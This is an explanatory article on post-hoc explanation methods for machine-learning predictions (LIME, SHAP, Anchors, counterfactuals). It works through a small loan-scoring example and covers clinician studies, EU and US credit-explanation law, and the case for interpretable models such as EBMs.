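# Explaining machine-learning predictions with LIME, SHAP, Anchors and counterfactuals: uses and limits

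## Post-hoc explanations and the loan example used throughout

A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has set by working through examples. A lender might take the records of several thousand past borrowers, each marked as repaid or not repaid, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the formula's output fits the records reasonably well. The lender then uses the fixed formula to calculate a score from each new applicant's details, and approves or refuses the loan based on that score. Details such as income, or whether the file shows a default, are called features. The features may be words in a model that sorts texts, or patches of the image in one that sorts pictures.

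The score comes without reasons, and because many models contain millions of numbers, a person cannot find the reasons by reading the formula. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to explain a particular output by running a separate procedure on the finished model. LIME, SHAP, Anchors and counterfactual explanations, all published between 2016 and 2018, are among the best-known procedures.

### Black boxes and interpretable models

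In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if it is proprietary and so hidden from outsiders. *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, a draft specification from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, calls a system that yields only its outputs a "closed box" and one whose workings are unintelligible even on inspection an "opaque box". A system can easily be one without being the other. A bank's ten-line scorecard is closed to the applicant, though the bank can read it easily, and a large neural network is opaque even if anyone can download it. Whether something is a black box therefore depends partly on who is looking, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines the term so that a model may be opaque to some of the people concerned and a "glass box" to others.

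An interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules or a sum of one-feature curves. Rudin declines to give a single definition because what counts as readable varies by field, but usually the designer has constrained the model's form. An interpretable model needs no separate method to explain it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who propose the post-hoc method SHAP, agree in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. They use an "explanation model", defined as any interpretable approximation of the original, only when the original is complex.

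A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and only approximates it, so the two can differ. Rudin argues that they must differ somewhere, because an explanation that matched a black-box model everywhere could replace it.

The line between the two approaches is less clear than this suggests. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on the subject, notes that multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient in a linear regression and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP. For this interpretable model, a standard post-hoc method therefore amounts to simple arithmetic. A claim that a model is interpretable also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that researchers had treated attention mechanisms (the parts of a language model that weight some words above others) as inherently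 interpretable until later work cast doubt on this.

Researchers do not agree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. The published ISO/IEC specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some treat explainability as a precondition of interpretability, and others use the words interchangeably. Practitioners agree more. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 language-technology experts understood explainability to concern a model's output and decision, and 10 of 15 understood interpretability to concern the model's internal workings. The majority usage works well enough. It describes models as interpretable or not, and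 explanations as accounts of outputs.

### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose a lender's model has three yes/no features. J is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, S is 1 if the applicant has savings, and D is 1 if there is a past default; otherwise each is 0. The score is

Score = 0.2 + 0.2J + 0.4JS − 0.1D

and the lender approves the loan at 0.5 or more. All eight combinations are equally common among applicants.

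| Steady job (J) | Savings (S) | Past default (D) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.2 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 0.1 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 0.2 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 0.4 | refuse |
| **yes** | **no** | **yes** | **0.3** | **refuse** |
| yes | yes | no | 0.8 | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.7 | approve |

Only the two kinds of applicant with both a job and savings get the loan. The average score over the eight rows is 0.35. The applicant who wants an explanation is in the bold row and has a job, no savings and a past default. This applicant's score is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the lender refuses the loan.

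The loan model is a known formula that was not learned from data, so we can check each explanation against it. The four methods can still treat it as a black box by submitting applicants and reading the scores. With a real black box, we couldn't make this check because we wouldn't know the formula.

The term 0.4JS counts only when J and S are both 1, so the effect of savings depends on whether the applicant has a job. Pairs of rows in the table that differ only in savings show this. Without a job, savings change nothing, and the output stays at 0.2 or 0.1. With a job, savings add 0.4, which is the difference between refusal and approval. Half the applicants have a job, so the average effect of savings is 0.2, although that figure is not correct for any individual applicant. The effect of a job also varies, from 0.2 for a person without savings to 0.6 for a person with them.

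Statisticians call this an interaction. An explanation that gives one number per feature has to allocate the 0.4, and different procedures can allocate it differently without making an arithmetical mistake. Most of the difficulties the four methods have with this small model come from the interaction, and trained models contain interactions on a larger scale. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) show an interaction in a model that judges whether a sentence is favourable. The word "not" pushes the model towards a favourable judgement in "This movie is not bad", and a reader who expected the same effect in a sentence containing "not good" would get the model's behaviour backwards.

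### Four forms of answer

A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, while a local explanation concerns one prediction. "The model approves people who have both a job and savings" is a global explanation, and an answer to "why did this applicant get 0.3?" is a local one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, that a feature that matters a great deal across the whole model may not matter for a particular prediction. In the loan model, for example, savings matter overall but not for an applicant without a job.

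All four methods give local explanations, and all four can be model-agnostic, meaning that they need only the model's inputs and outputs. (SHAP also has faster versions that exploit the structure of particular kinds of model.) An analyst can therefore apply them to a closed box as well as an opaque one, and can keep the same method when the lender swaps the model for another. What takes the place of looking inside is perturbation: alter a copy of the input, feed it in, see what happens to the output. *Methods Overview* gives the general recipe as sampling some data, intervening on it, collecting the model's predictions and aggregating them. For the refused applicant, adding savings moves the score from 0.3 to 0.7. Clearing the default moves it to 0.4, and taking away the job moves it to 0.1. An analyst could learn all this without ever seeing the formula. The methods differ in which altered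 copies they try and in what they make of the results:

- A LIME explanation is a set of weights, one per feature, read off a simple model that imitates the black box in the neighbourhood of this applicant.
- A SHAP explanation is a share of the output for each feature, with the shares adding up to the gap between the average score of 0.35 and this applicant's 0.3.
- An anchor is a rule that is enough on its own to settle the decision, or nearly so, such as "no savings, therefore refused".
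- A counterfactual explanation is a change that would have flipped the decision, such as "with savings, you would have got the loan".

LIME and SHAP assign numbers, called attributions, to features. Anchors and counterfactuals pick out a few features without assigning them numbers. In a case like this one, they also explain the decision, while attributions usually explain the score. The past default (D) lowers every score it affects by 0.1, so it belongs in an explanation of the score. But changing D alone never moves a score across the 0.5 decision threshold, so an explanation of the refusal can omit it.

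All four methods build on earlier work. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) traces explanations similar to its own back to early rule-based expert systems, which could justify a recommended tax cut by listing its preconditions and noting that current conditions met them. Researchers had also tried to imitate a whole black box with one readable model; the Anchors paper cites a decision-tree version from 1996. But a tree small enough to read is usually too small to capture the whole model. LIME's contribution in 2016 was to require the imitation to match the model only near one input.

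SHAP followed in 2017. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods all explained a prediction as a sum with one term per feature, and proved that only one way of choosing the terms satisfies three properties they thought desirable. Those terms are Shapley values, which come from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Others had already used Shapley values to explain predictions, notably Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose sampling method Lundberg and Lee count among the six.

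Counterfactual explanations came from an argument about European data-protection law. Wachter and colleagues started from the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argued that none of these requires looking inside the model. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan that would have been approved at £45,000. They took the idea of a "closest possible world", one that differs as little as possible from the actual world, from philosophers' work on counterfactual statements, particularly David Lewis's. Anchors came last, in 2018, from the same three people who had made LIME, partly as a criticism of it. Readers of a LIME explanation could not tell how far from the original case it still applied, whereas Anchors gives a rule that covers exactly the cases that meet its conditions.

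*XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method called DiCE among the methods commonly used in practice. At least some fields use SHAP far more than LIME. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of health research, 21 of the 22 studies that applied explanation methods used SHAP and one used LIME.

### Faithful to the model, or plausible to the reader

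Without the past default, the refused applicant's score would be 0.4 and the lender would still refuse. So if the lender wrote to the applicant, "We turned you down because of your past default," that would be wrong as an account of this model. The applicant would probably believe it anyway, because lenders do turn people down for past defaults.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They therefore argue that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks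 right, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation.

An explanation can look absurd and still expose a fault in the classifier, so a reader who accepts only sensible-looking explanations may miss the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had relied on an accident of the data.

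Matching the model's predictions does not make an explanation faithful either. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that race had weight in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores fairly well even if the original never uses it. She does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that the imitation could not show that it uses race. The loan model has a milder version of the problem. The rule "Approve if job and savings" reproduces all eight decisions without mentioning the default, though the model uses the default in every score.

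Since a post-hoc explanation of a complex model leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. That seems right, but it requires a way to measure faithfulness, and for real models the actual reasoning isn't available for comparison. Researchers rely instead on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

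Stability is easier to measure. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly or when someone computes it again. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and compared LIME and SHAP on two small classifiers. Both methods were stable on a linear classifier, but on a two-layer neural network, explanations for some neighbouring points varied considerably. They also asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself is not, and for someone debugging a model the answer may well be no. A stable explanation can also be unfaithful. For example, the lender could send the same incorrect letter about defaults to every refused applicant who has a default.

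Explanations that change when recomputed are harder to excuse, because nothing about the case has changed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same credit model and the same refused applicant. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the other, they were savings, checking-account status and credit history. SHAP usually works from random samples, because the exact calculation becomes unmanageable when there are many features. This report's loan model has three yes/no features and so only eight possible rows, which means its SHAP values can be calculated exactly.

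## Deciding who the explanation is for

Other people besides the refused applicant have reasons to ask about the score of 0.3. The developer who trained the loan model may want to know whether it has learned something it should not have. A loan officer has to decide whether to accept the score, and a regulator may want to know whether the lender treats applicants lawfully. An explanation that is useful to one of these people can be useless to another.

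It therefore makes sense to start from the question and then choose the method. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) did this in *The explanation dialogues* when they picked methods for a study of credit decisions. They used a table by Liao and Varshney that lists the questions people ask about a system and the methods that can answer each. The table is based on interviews with designers of explanation tools. Someone who asks how the model works overall needs a description of the general effect of its features, or a set of rules, while someone who asks what would have to be different for another result needs a counterfactual.

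### Developers looking for faults

A developer looking for a fault usually doesn't know which feature is causing it, and so needs attributions, which cover every feature, including those with small effects. Suppose many of the lender's default records belong to the wrong people. SHAP gives the past default a share of −0.05 for every applicant who has one and +0.05 for every applicant who doesn't, so a developer reading down the eight rows would see that the model uses the faulty field. Anchors and counterfactuals wouldn't reveal this, because the past default never determines a decision.

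An anchor is more useful when the fault is large. If the word "Posting" alone determined the label of a newsgroup post, a rule showing this would be harder to overlook than a weight in a list.

In an early study of practice, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at organisations that used explanation methods or wanted to. Most of the deployments they found served engineers debugging their own models, and few reached the people the models affected. A survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals, cited by Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, had a similar result. Only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used. That is eleven people in one sector, too few to show how much practice has changed since 2020.

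### Professionals acting on a prediction

A doctor or loan officer has to decide whether to believe the prediction for a particular case and then what to do, and often has information about the case that the model wasn't given. Attributions help with deciding whether to believe the prediction, because the professional can compare them with their own judgement of what matters. For deciding what to do, it is often more useful to see how the prediction changes when a chosen input changes, though the useful change is not necessarily the one a counterfactual method would pick. For example, a loan officer who knows that the default on file is a clerical error wants to see the score without it.

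Haas and colleagues tested three of the four forms of explanation with their intended users. They had built a prototype that estimates the risk of decompensation, a rapid worsening of heart failure, using a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on 173 sets of blood values from a German university hospital. They interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and one internist. Eight of the fifteen had never used AI at work. Everyone saw the same patient and predicted risk, explained by a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactual scenarios and an anchor rule using two blood values. The interviewers briefly introduced each format, varied the order, asked about comprehension, completeness and trust, among other things, and finally asked participants to rank the formats.

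| Explanation | Mean rank (1 is best) | Main attraction | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.26 | quick visual overview | no normal ranges, no trend over time |
| Counterfactuals | 2.20 | what-if reasoning | too many numbers, some changes impossible |
| Anchors | 2.53 | read in seconds | too simple, nothing new |

Twelve of the 15 put SHAP first. Ten put Anchors last, although two liked it best.

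The complaints are more informative than the ranking. Ten participants found the two-value rule too simple, and one said he learned nothing new from it. Others objected that the rule covered every risk from 67% to 100%, a range too wide to help decide which patient to see first. An anchor explains why a case falls into a class, here the class that triggers an alert, but these doctors wanted to compare patients within that class.

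Six people first read the three counterfactual scenarios as a sequence in time. More worryingly, some of the suggested changes made no medical sense. One scenario had a sodium level that a cardiologist called incompatible with life. Another implied raising haemoglobin, which might prompt a careless reader to order a transfusion. A counterfactual describes what would change the model's output, but a doctor can easily mistake that for what would help the patient.

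SHAP's popularity should also be interpreted with care. Ten participants said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical reasoning, and one cardiologist said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Such agreement makes an explanation plausible, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. Seven participants were also unsure at some point what the SHAP values meant, though a short explanation usually cleared this up. Fewer had comparable trouble with either of the other formats.

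The study's results also don't show how much of the preference was for the method and how much was for its display. SHAP was shown as a coloured chart, the counterfactuals as a table of figures and the anchor as text, and several of the doctors said they liked the chart. The counterfactuals might have done better with a better display. Each participant saw only one example per method, and one of the two interviewers had helped to build the prototype. Still, Haas and colleagues discuss two smaller studies in which clinicians also preferred SHAP.

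Eight of the 15 participants wanted more than one kind of explanation. One suggested showing SHAP by default, with the counterfactuals a click away. Haas and colleagues recommend roughly this, adding anchors where a simple threshold is useful. Participants had suggested anchors for discharge letters and for doctors working outside their own specialty. The design is sensible for people who are short of time, but the evidence for it is only that clinicians liked the idea. Other experiments have tested whether such explanations improve decisions.

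### People subject to a decision

The refused applicant may want to get the loan next time. A counterfactual is the obvious explanation to give, because it shows that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had savings. The other forms are less useful here. For this applicant, SHAP attributes +0.15 to the job, −0.15 to the lack of savings and −0.05 to the default. Someone reading that list could reasonably spend a year clearing the default, reapply and be refused again.

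The anchor "no savings, therefore refused" would prevent that mistake, since it means that changing anything else will not help. But it does not mean that savings are enough. An applicant with neither a job nor savings could receive the same anchor, build up savings, and still be refused.

Some applicants want to know why they were refused a loan rather than how to get one. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, describe Jane, a retired woman of 67 whose bank refuses her a loan to renovate her house. She wonders whether the reason was her age, her retirement or something else. A counterfactual that mentions only her savings wouldn't tell her. Her age might have lowered her score, but the counterfactual could omit it because she can't change it. To contest the decision, she needs to know which factors counted against her, so an attribution is the better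 start.

Ahn and Alikhani asked lay people to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios that included loan refusal and medical diagnosis. Some styles contrasted the person's situation with a hypothetical one, some with other people's situations or the person's own past, and one listed all the causes. The contrastive explanations were not, in general, the most preferred or the best understood, though psychologists and philosophers have often held that people prefer them, which is a standard argument for counterfactuals. Preferences depended on the person and the situation. Participants rated imagined decisions, so the results are weak evidence of what people would do with a real refusal letter, but they are a reason not to send everyone a counterfactual on the grounds that it is the natural form of explanation.

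### Auditors and regulators

An auditor needs to know how the model treats all applicants, and even a good explanation of one applicant's result covers only that applicant. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) apply this distinction strictly in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, requires the makers of high-risk systems to document the system's design and logic. Sovrano and colleagues rule out LIME, Anchors and the counterfactual method DiCE for this purpose because each explains a particular prediction. They accept SHAP because an analyst can average its values over many people to summarize the model.

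That seems a little too strict, because the objection to using a single local explanation does not apply to a large collection of them. An auditor could, for example, generate counterfactuals for ten thousand refused applicants and compare what the men and the women would have had to change.

Auditors also have reason to distrust any explanation the lender supplies, because the lender chose it. If they can query the model, they can test it on altered applications. Their findings may depend on whether they record scores or only decisions. An auditor who looked only at the loan model's approvals and refusals would conclude that it ignores defaults, but defaults would start to affect decisions if the lender later lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.35.

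### European data-protection law

The law entitles some people to an explanation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

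For years lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the point, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation".

The case began when a mobile operator refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although the operator had apparently received the opposite result. When the data-protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more, the agency claimed trade secrecy.

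An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should give the woman the mathematical formula, along with her data and the value assigned to each factor. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. However complex the calculation, the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that let her understand which of her personal data it had used. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

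That last remark comes close to describing the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. But it gives permission only to one court in one kind of case, and the person must still be able to understand which data the company used. A lender that wrote only "with savings, you would have got the loan" would leave out the job and the default, which also went into the score. A safer letter would list all three items, then state that savings would have changed the result and that clearing the default alone would not have.

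The other forms fit less well on their own. SHAP covers every feature, but a share of −0.05 relative to the average applicant is hardly plain language, and it doesn't show what would have changed the result. An anchor is plain enough but can omit data that the model used. LIME's weights are also hard to put in plain language, and they come from an approximation of the model. Any post-hoc method can produce an unfaithful explanation, and a company that sends one has not described the procedure "actually applied".

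State and colleagues asked legal experts about explanations of this kind shortly before the judgment. They trained a random forest on German credit data and explained its decisions with SHAP, DiCE and LORE, which gives one rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite one. Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of a bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' view of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would let the customer exercise their rights, and the Court of Justice of the European Union later reasoned the same way.

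The Court held that a company can't refuse to disclose information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. So the formula that was no use to the customer may still reach someone who can test it and find out whether the explanation she received was true.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, objects that the amendment would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the proposal. A Council of the European Union note for a meeting on 24 April 2026 shows that the member states were still negotiating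 the GDPR changes.

### The AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes its central requirement, which is that the organisation using a high-risk system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is one of the listed high-risk uses. The right covers decisions based on a system's output, so the lender would owe an explanation even if a loan officer had made the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions.

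For now the right is probably out of reach. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems. For credit scoring and the other listed uses, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The regulation left Article 86 itself alone, so on paper that article has applied since August 2026. But it depends on a class of systems that the postponed rules define, and the likeliest reading is that nobody can rely on it against a lender before December 2027. Even then, a model already in use by that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender could keep an old credit model outside the Act for years. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

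Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank the methods by how well they meet Article 86. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, then weighted the scores by what they thought the article required. SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1 and Anchors second with 0.68. Applying their formula to their published scores gives 0.67 for DiCE, a counterfactual method, and 0.40 for LIME, so the gap between Anchors and DiCE is negligible.

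The ranking depends on scores that are judgements. ChatGPT drafted them and the researchers revised every one. They gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability, which is hard to reconcile with the conflicting results that Hwang and colleagues got from two runs. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness assume exact SHAP values rather than the usual approximations. Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores do not prove compliance. None of the four methods can describe the system's role in the procedure, such as whether loan officers ever overrule its score, which only the lender knows.

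### Specific reasons in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which long predates these methods, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have led to approval.

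A short list of factors is much closer to an attribution than to a counterfactual. The commentary suggests that a lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. For a scorecard that adds up points, the first method is the SHAP calculation, and the second is the same calculation with a different comparison group.

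The loan model is not a simple sum, because job and savings interact, but SHAP can still make both comparisons. Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant loses 0.15 for having no savings and 0.05 for the default. Compared with the approved applicants, who all have savings, the losses are 0.40 and 0.05. Lack of savings is the larger loss in both comparisons. It is less clear whether the default also counts as a principal reason, since it makes up a quarter of the total loss in the first comparison and a ninth in the second. The anchor and the counterfactual would both lead the lender to give lack of savings as the only reason. Lack of savings did decide the case, but the notice would be incomplete if the default also counts as a principal reason.

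## Deciding whether to use a black box at all

A lender could avoid the risk of unfaithful explanations by using an interpretable model. The usual reason not to is that people expect a simple, readable model to predict less accurately.

### The accuracy-interpretability trade-off

The trade-off is the accuracy a user loses by considering only models that people can read. In symbols,

Cost of interpretability = (lowest error of any readable model) − (lowest error of any model)

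where both errors are for new cases. Readable models are included in "any model", so the cost can't be negative, but it can be zero. Nobody knows either quantity for a real problem. Analysts compare the best models of each kind that they have managed to train, and here the readable one sometimes wins, because a complex model can fit accidents in its training data.

Suppose an analyst may replace the loan model only with a sum of separate effects, without the term 0.4JS. The closest such formula, by least squares, is

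Additive score = 0.1 + 0.4J + 0.2S − 0.1D

Its score differs from the original score by exactly 0.1 in each of the eight rows. At the old threshold of 0.5, it approves applicants with a job, no savings and no default, whom the original refuses. If the analyst raises the threshold to 0.55, all eight decisions match. The restriction therefore matters only if the lender needs accurate scores rather than just the decisions.

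The original formula, the additive formula with its higher threshold, and the rule "approve if job and savings" now all make the same decisions. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe it as common in real prediction tasks, where several models reach nearly the same accuracy with different features or structures. Accuracy alone therefore can't justify choosing one of them.

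Rudin uses the effect to argue that accurate, readable models probably exist in many fields. Many models can fit a limited dataset about equally well, and if that set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. She offers this as a reason to look for such a model, not as proof that one exists. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally on the same data. This supports her argument but doesn't settle it, because a large set of good models could still consist entirely of complicated ones.

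### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because otherwise it could replace the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, who have no way of knowing. Where an interpretable model is equally accurate, using a black box adds this risk without improving accuracy.

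Her main example is COMPAS, a score used by courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar error rates. COMPAS's longer questionnaire also leaves more room for mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error among 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

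In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and her own team won a prize with one.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is convincing for an explanation that imitates the whole model, but less so for a local one. "With savings, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the loan model, and anyone with access can confirm it with one query, even though the sentence is too incomplete to replace the model. Rudin also objects to incomplete explanations, and points out that a counterfactual may recommend a small change when the applicant would find a different one easier. That objection is fair, but it is separate from the claim that explanations are unfaithful to the model.

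Another reply is that many people who want an explanation didn't choose the model and can't replace it. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so a defendant's problem is secrecy rather than complexity. She suggests regulation that forbids black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a less drastic alternative, she suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

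A model in a readable form can also be too large to understand as a whole. Hardly anyone could keep a decision tree with 200 conditions in mind, even though anyone can follow one of its branches. Similarly, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls sums of one-feature curves highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple". Rudin's partial answer is that a lender could use hundreds of refusal rules and show each applicant only one that applied, such as "at least four bad past trades". That explanation would be short and exact, but an auditor would still have to read all the rules.

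### Additive models and the Explainable Boosting Machine

The strongest readable models for tables are mostly generalized additive models, or GAMs. For features x₁ to xₖ, a GAM has the form

Prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is a straight line in linear regression but can be any curve in a GAM, so a GAM can represent a risk that falls until age 40 and then rises. A person reads the model by plotting the k curves. For a yes/no outcome, the sum usually gives the logarithm of the odds, which a fixed formula converts into a probability.

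Statisticians traditionally fitted the curves as splines, which are smooth curves made from simple pieces. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds them from small decision trees instead:

1. Start with the average outcome as the prediction for everyone.
2. Take one feature and fit a small tree, using only that feature, to the errors that remain. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to the prediction.
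3. Do the same for the next feature, and keep going round all the features, often for thousands of rounds.
4. Add up all the trees for each feature. The total is that feature's curve, and the individual trees are no longer needed.
5. Find the pairs of features that would reduce the remaining error most, and fit a two-way table for each.

The usual software also repeats the fitting on different samples of the data and averages the results, which makes the curves less jagged.

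Applied to the loan model's eight scores, the procedure starts from 0.35. It settles on +0.2 for having a job and −0.2 for not having one, +0.1 or −0.1 for savings, and −0.05 or +0.05 for the default. The refused applicant gets 0.35 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.40, which is 0.1 too high. The table for job and savings then adds 0.1 for applicants with both or neither and subtracts 0.1 for those with only one. That brings the applicant to 0.30, the correct score. (SHAP splits this −0.1 equally between job and savings, which is how it arrives at +0.15 and −0.15.)

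Ordinary boosted trees, such as the widely used XGBoost and LightGBM, correct their errors in the same gradual way, but a single tree can use many features. This lets them represent interactions among five or six features, but also makes them black boxes. An EBM usually includes interactions only between pairs of features, and keeps only a few of those pairs. With 50 features there are 1,225 possible pairs, and a table for each would be too much to read.

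### The pneumonia and asthma case

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s. American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But another model, a set of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

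In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that relied on the prediction and sent them home would have removed the care that kept their death rate low.

The researchers could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma once they knew about the problem. They were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't found, so they judged the network too risky to use on patients. They preferred logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable.

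Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, went back to the data with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted an additive model with pairwise interactions, the direct forerunner of today's EBM, to the records of 14,199 patients with 46 features. Its AUC was about 0.86, compared with about 0.85 for both a random forest and a boosted-tree model. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. The asthma effect reappeared, and the model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Doctors could inspect each of the model's curves and remove or redraw it.

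Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the fault, because hospitals had treated those patients the same way. If anything, removing the asthma effect would have lowered the measured accuracy. A post-hoc method might well have exposed the fault, because the SHAP values for asthma would have been negative for many patients. The additive model is easier to repair, since deleting its asthma curve is certain to remove asthma's direct effect. Even then, a related feature such as an asthma drug could carry the same pattern.

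### How large the gap is for tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. Choosing a less interpretable model therefore doesn't reliably improve accuracy, though it may in some cases.

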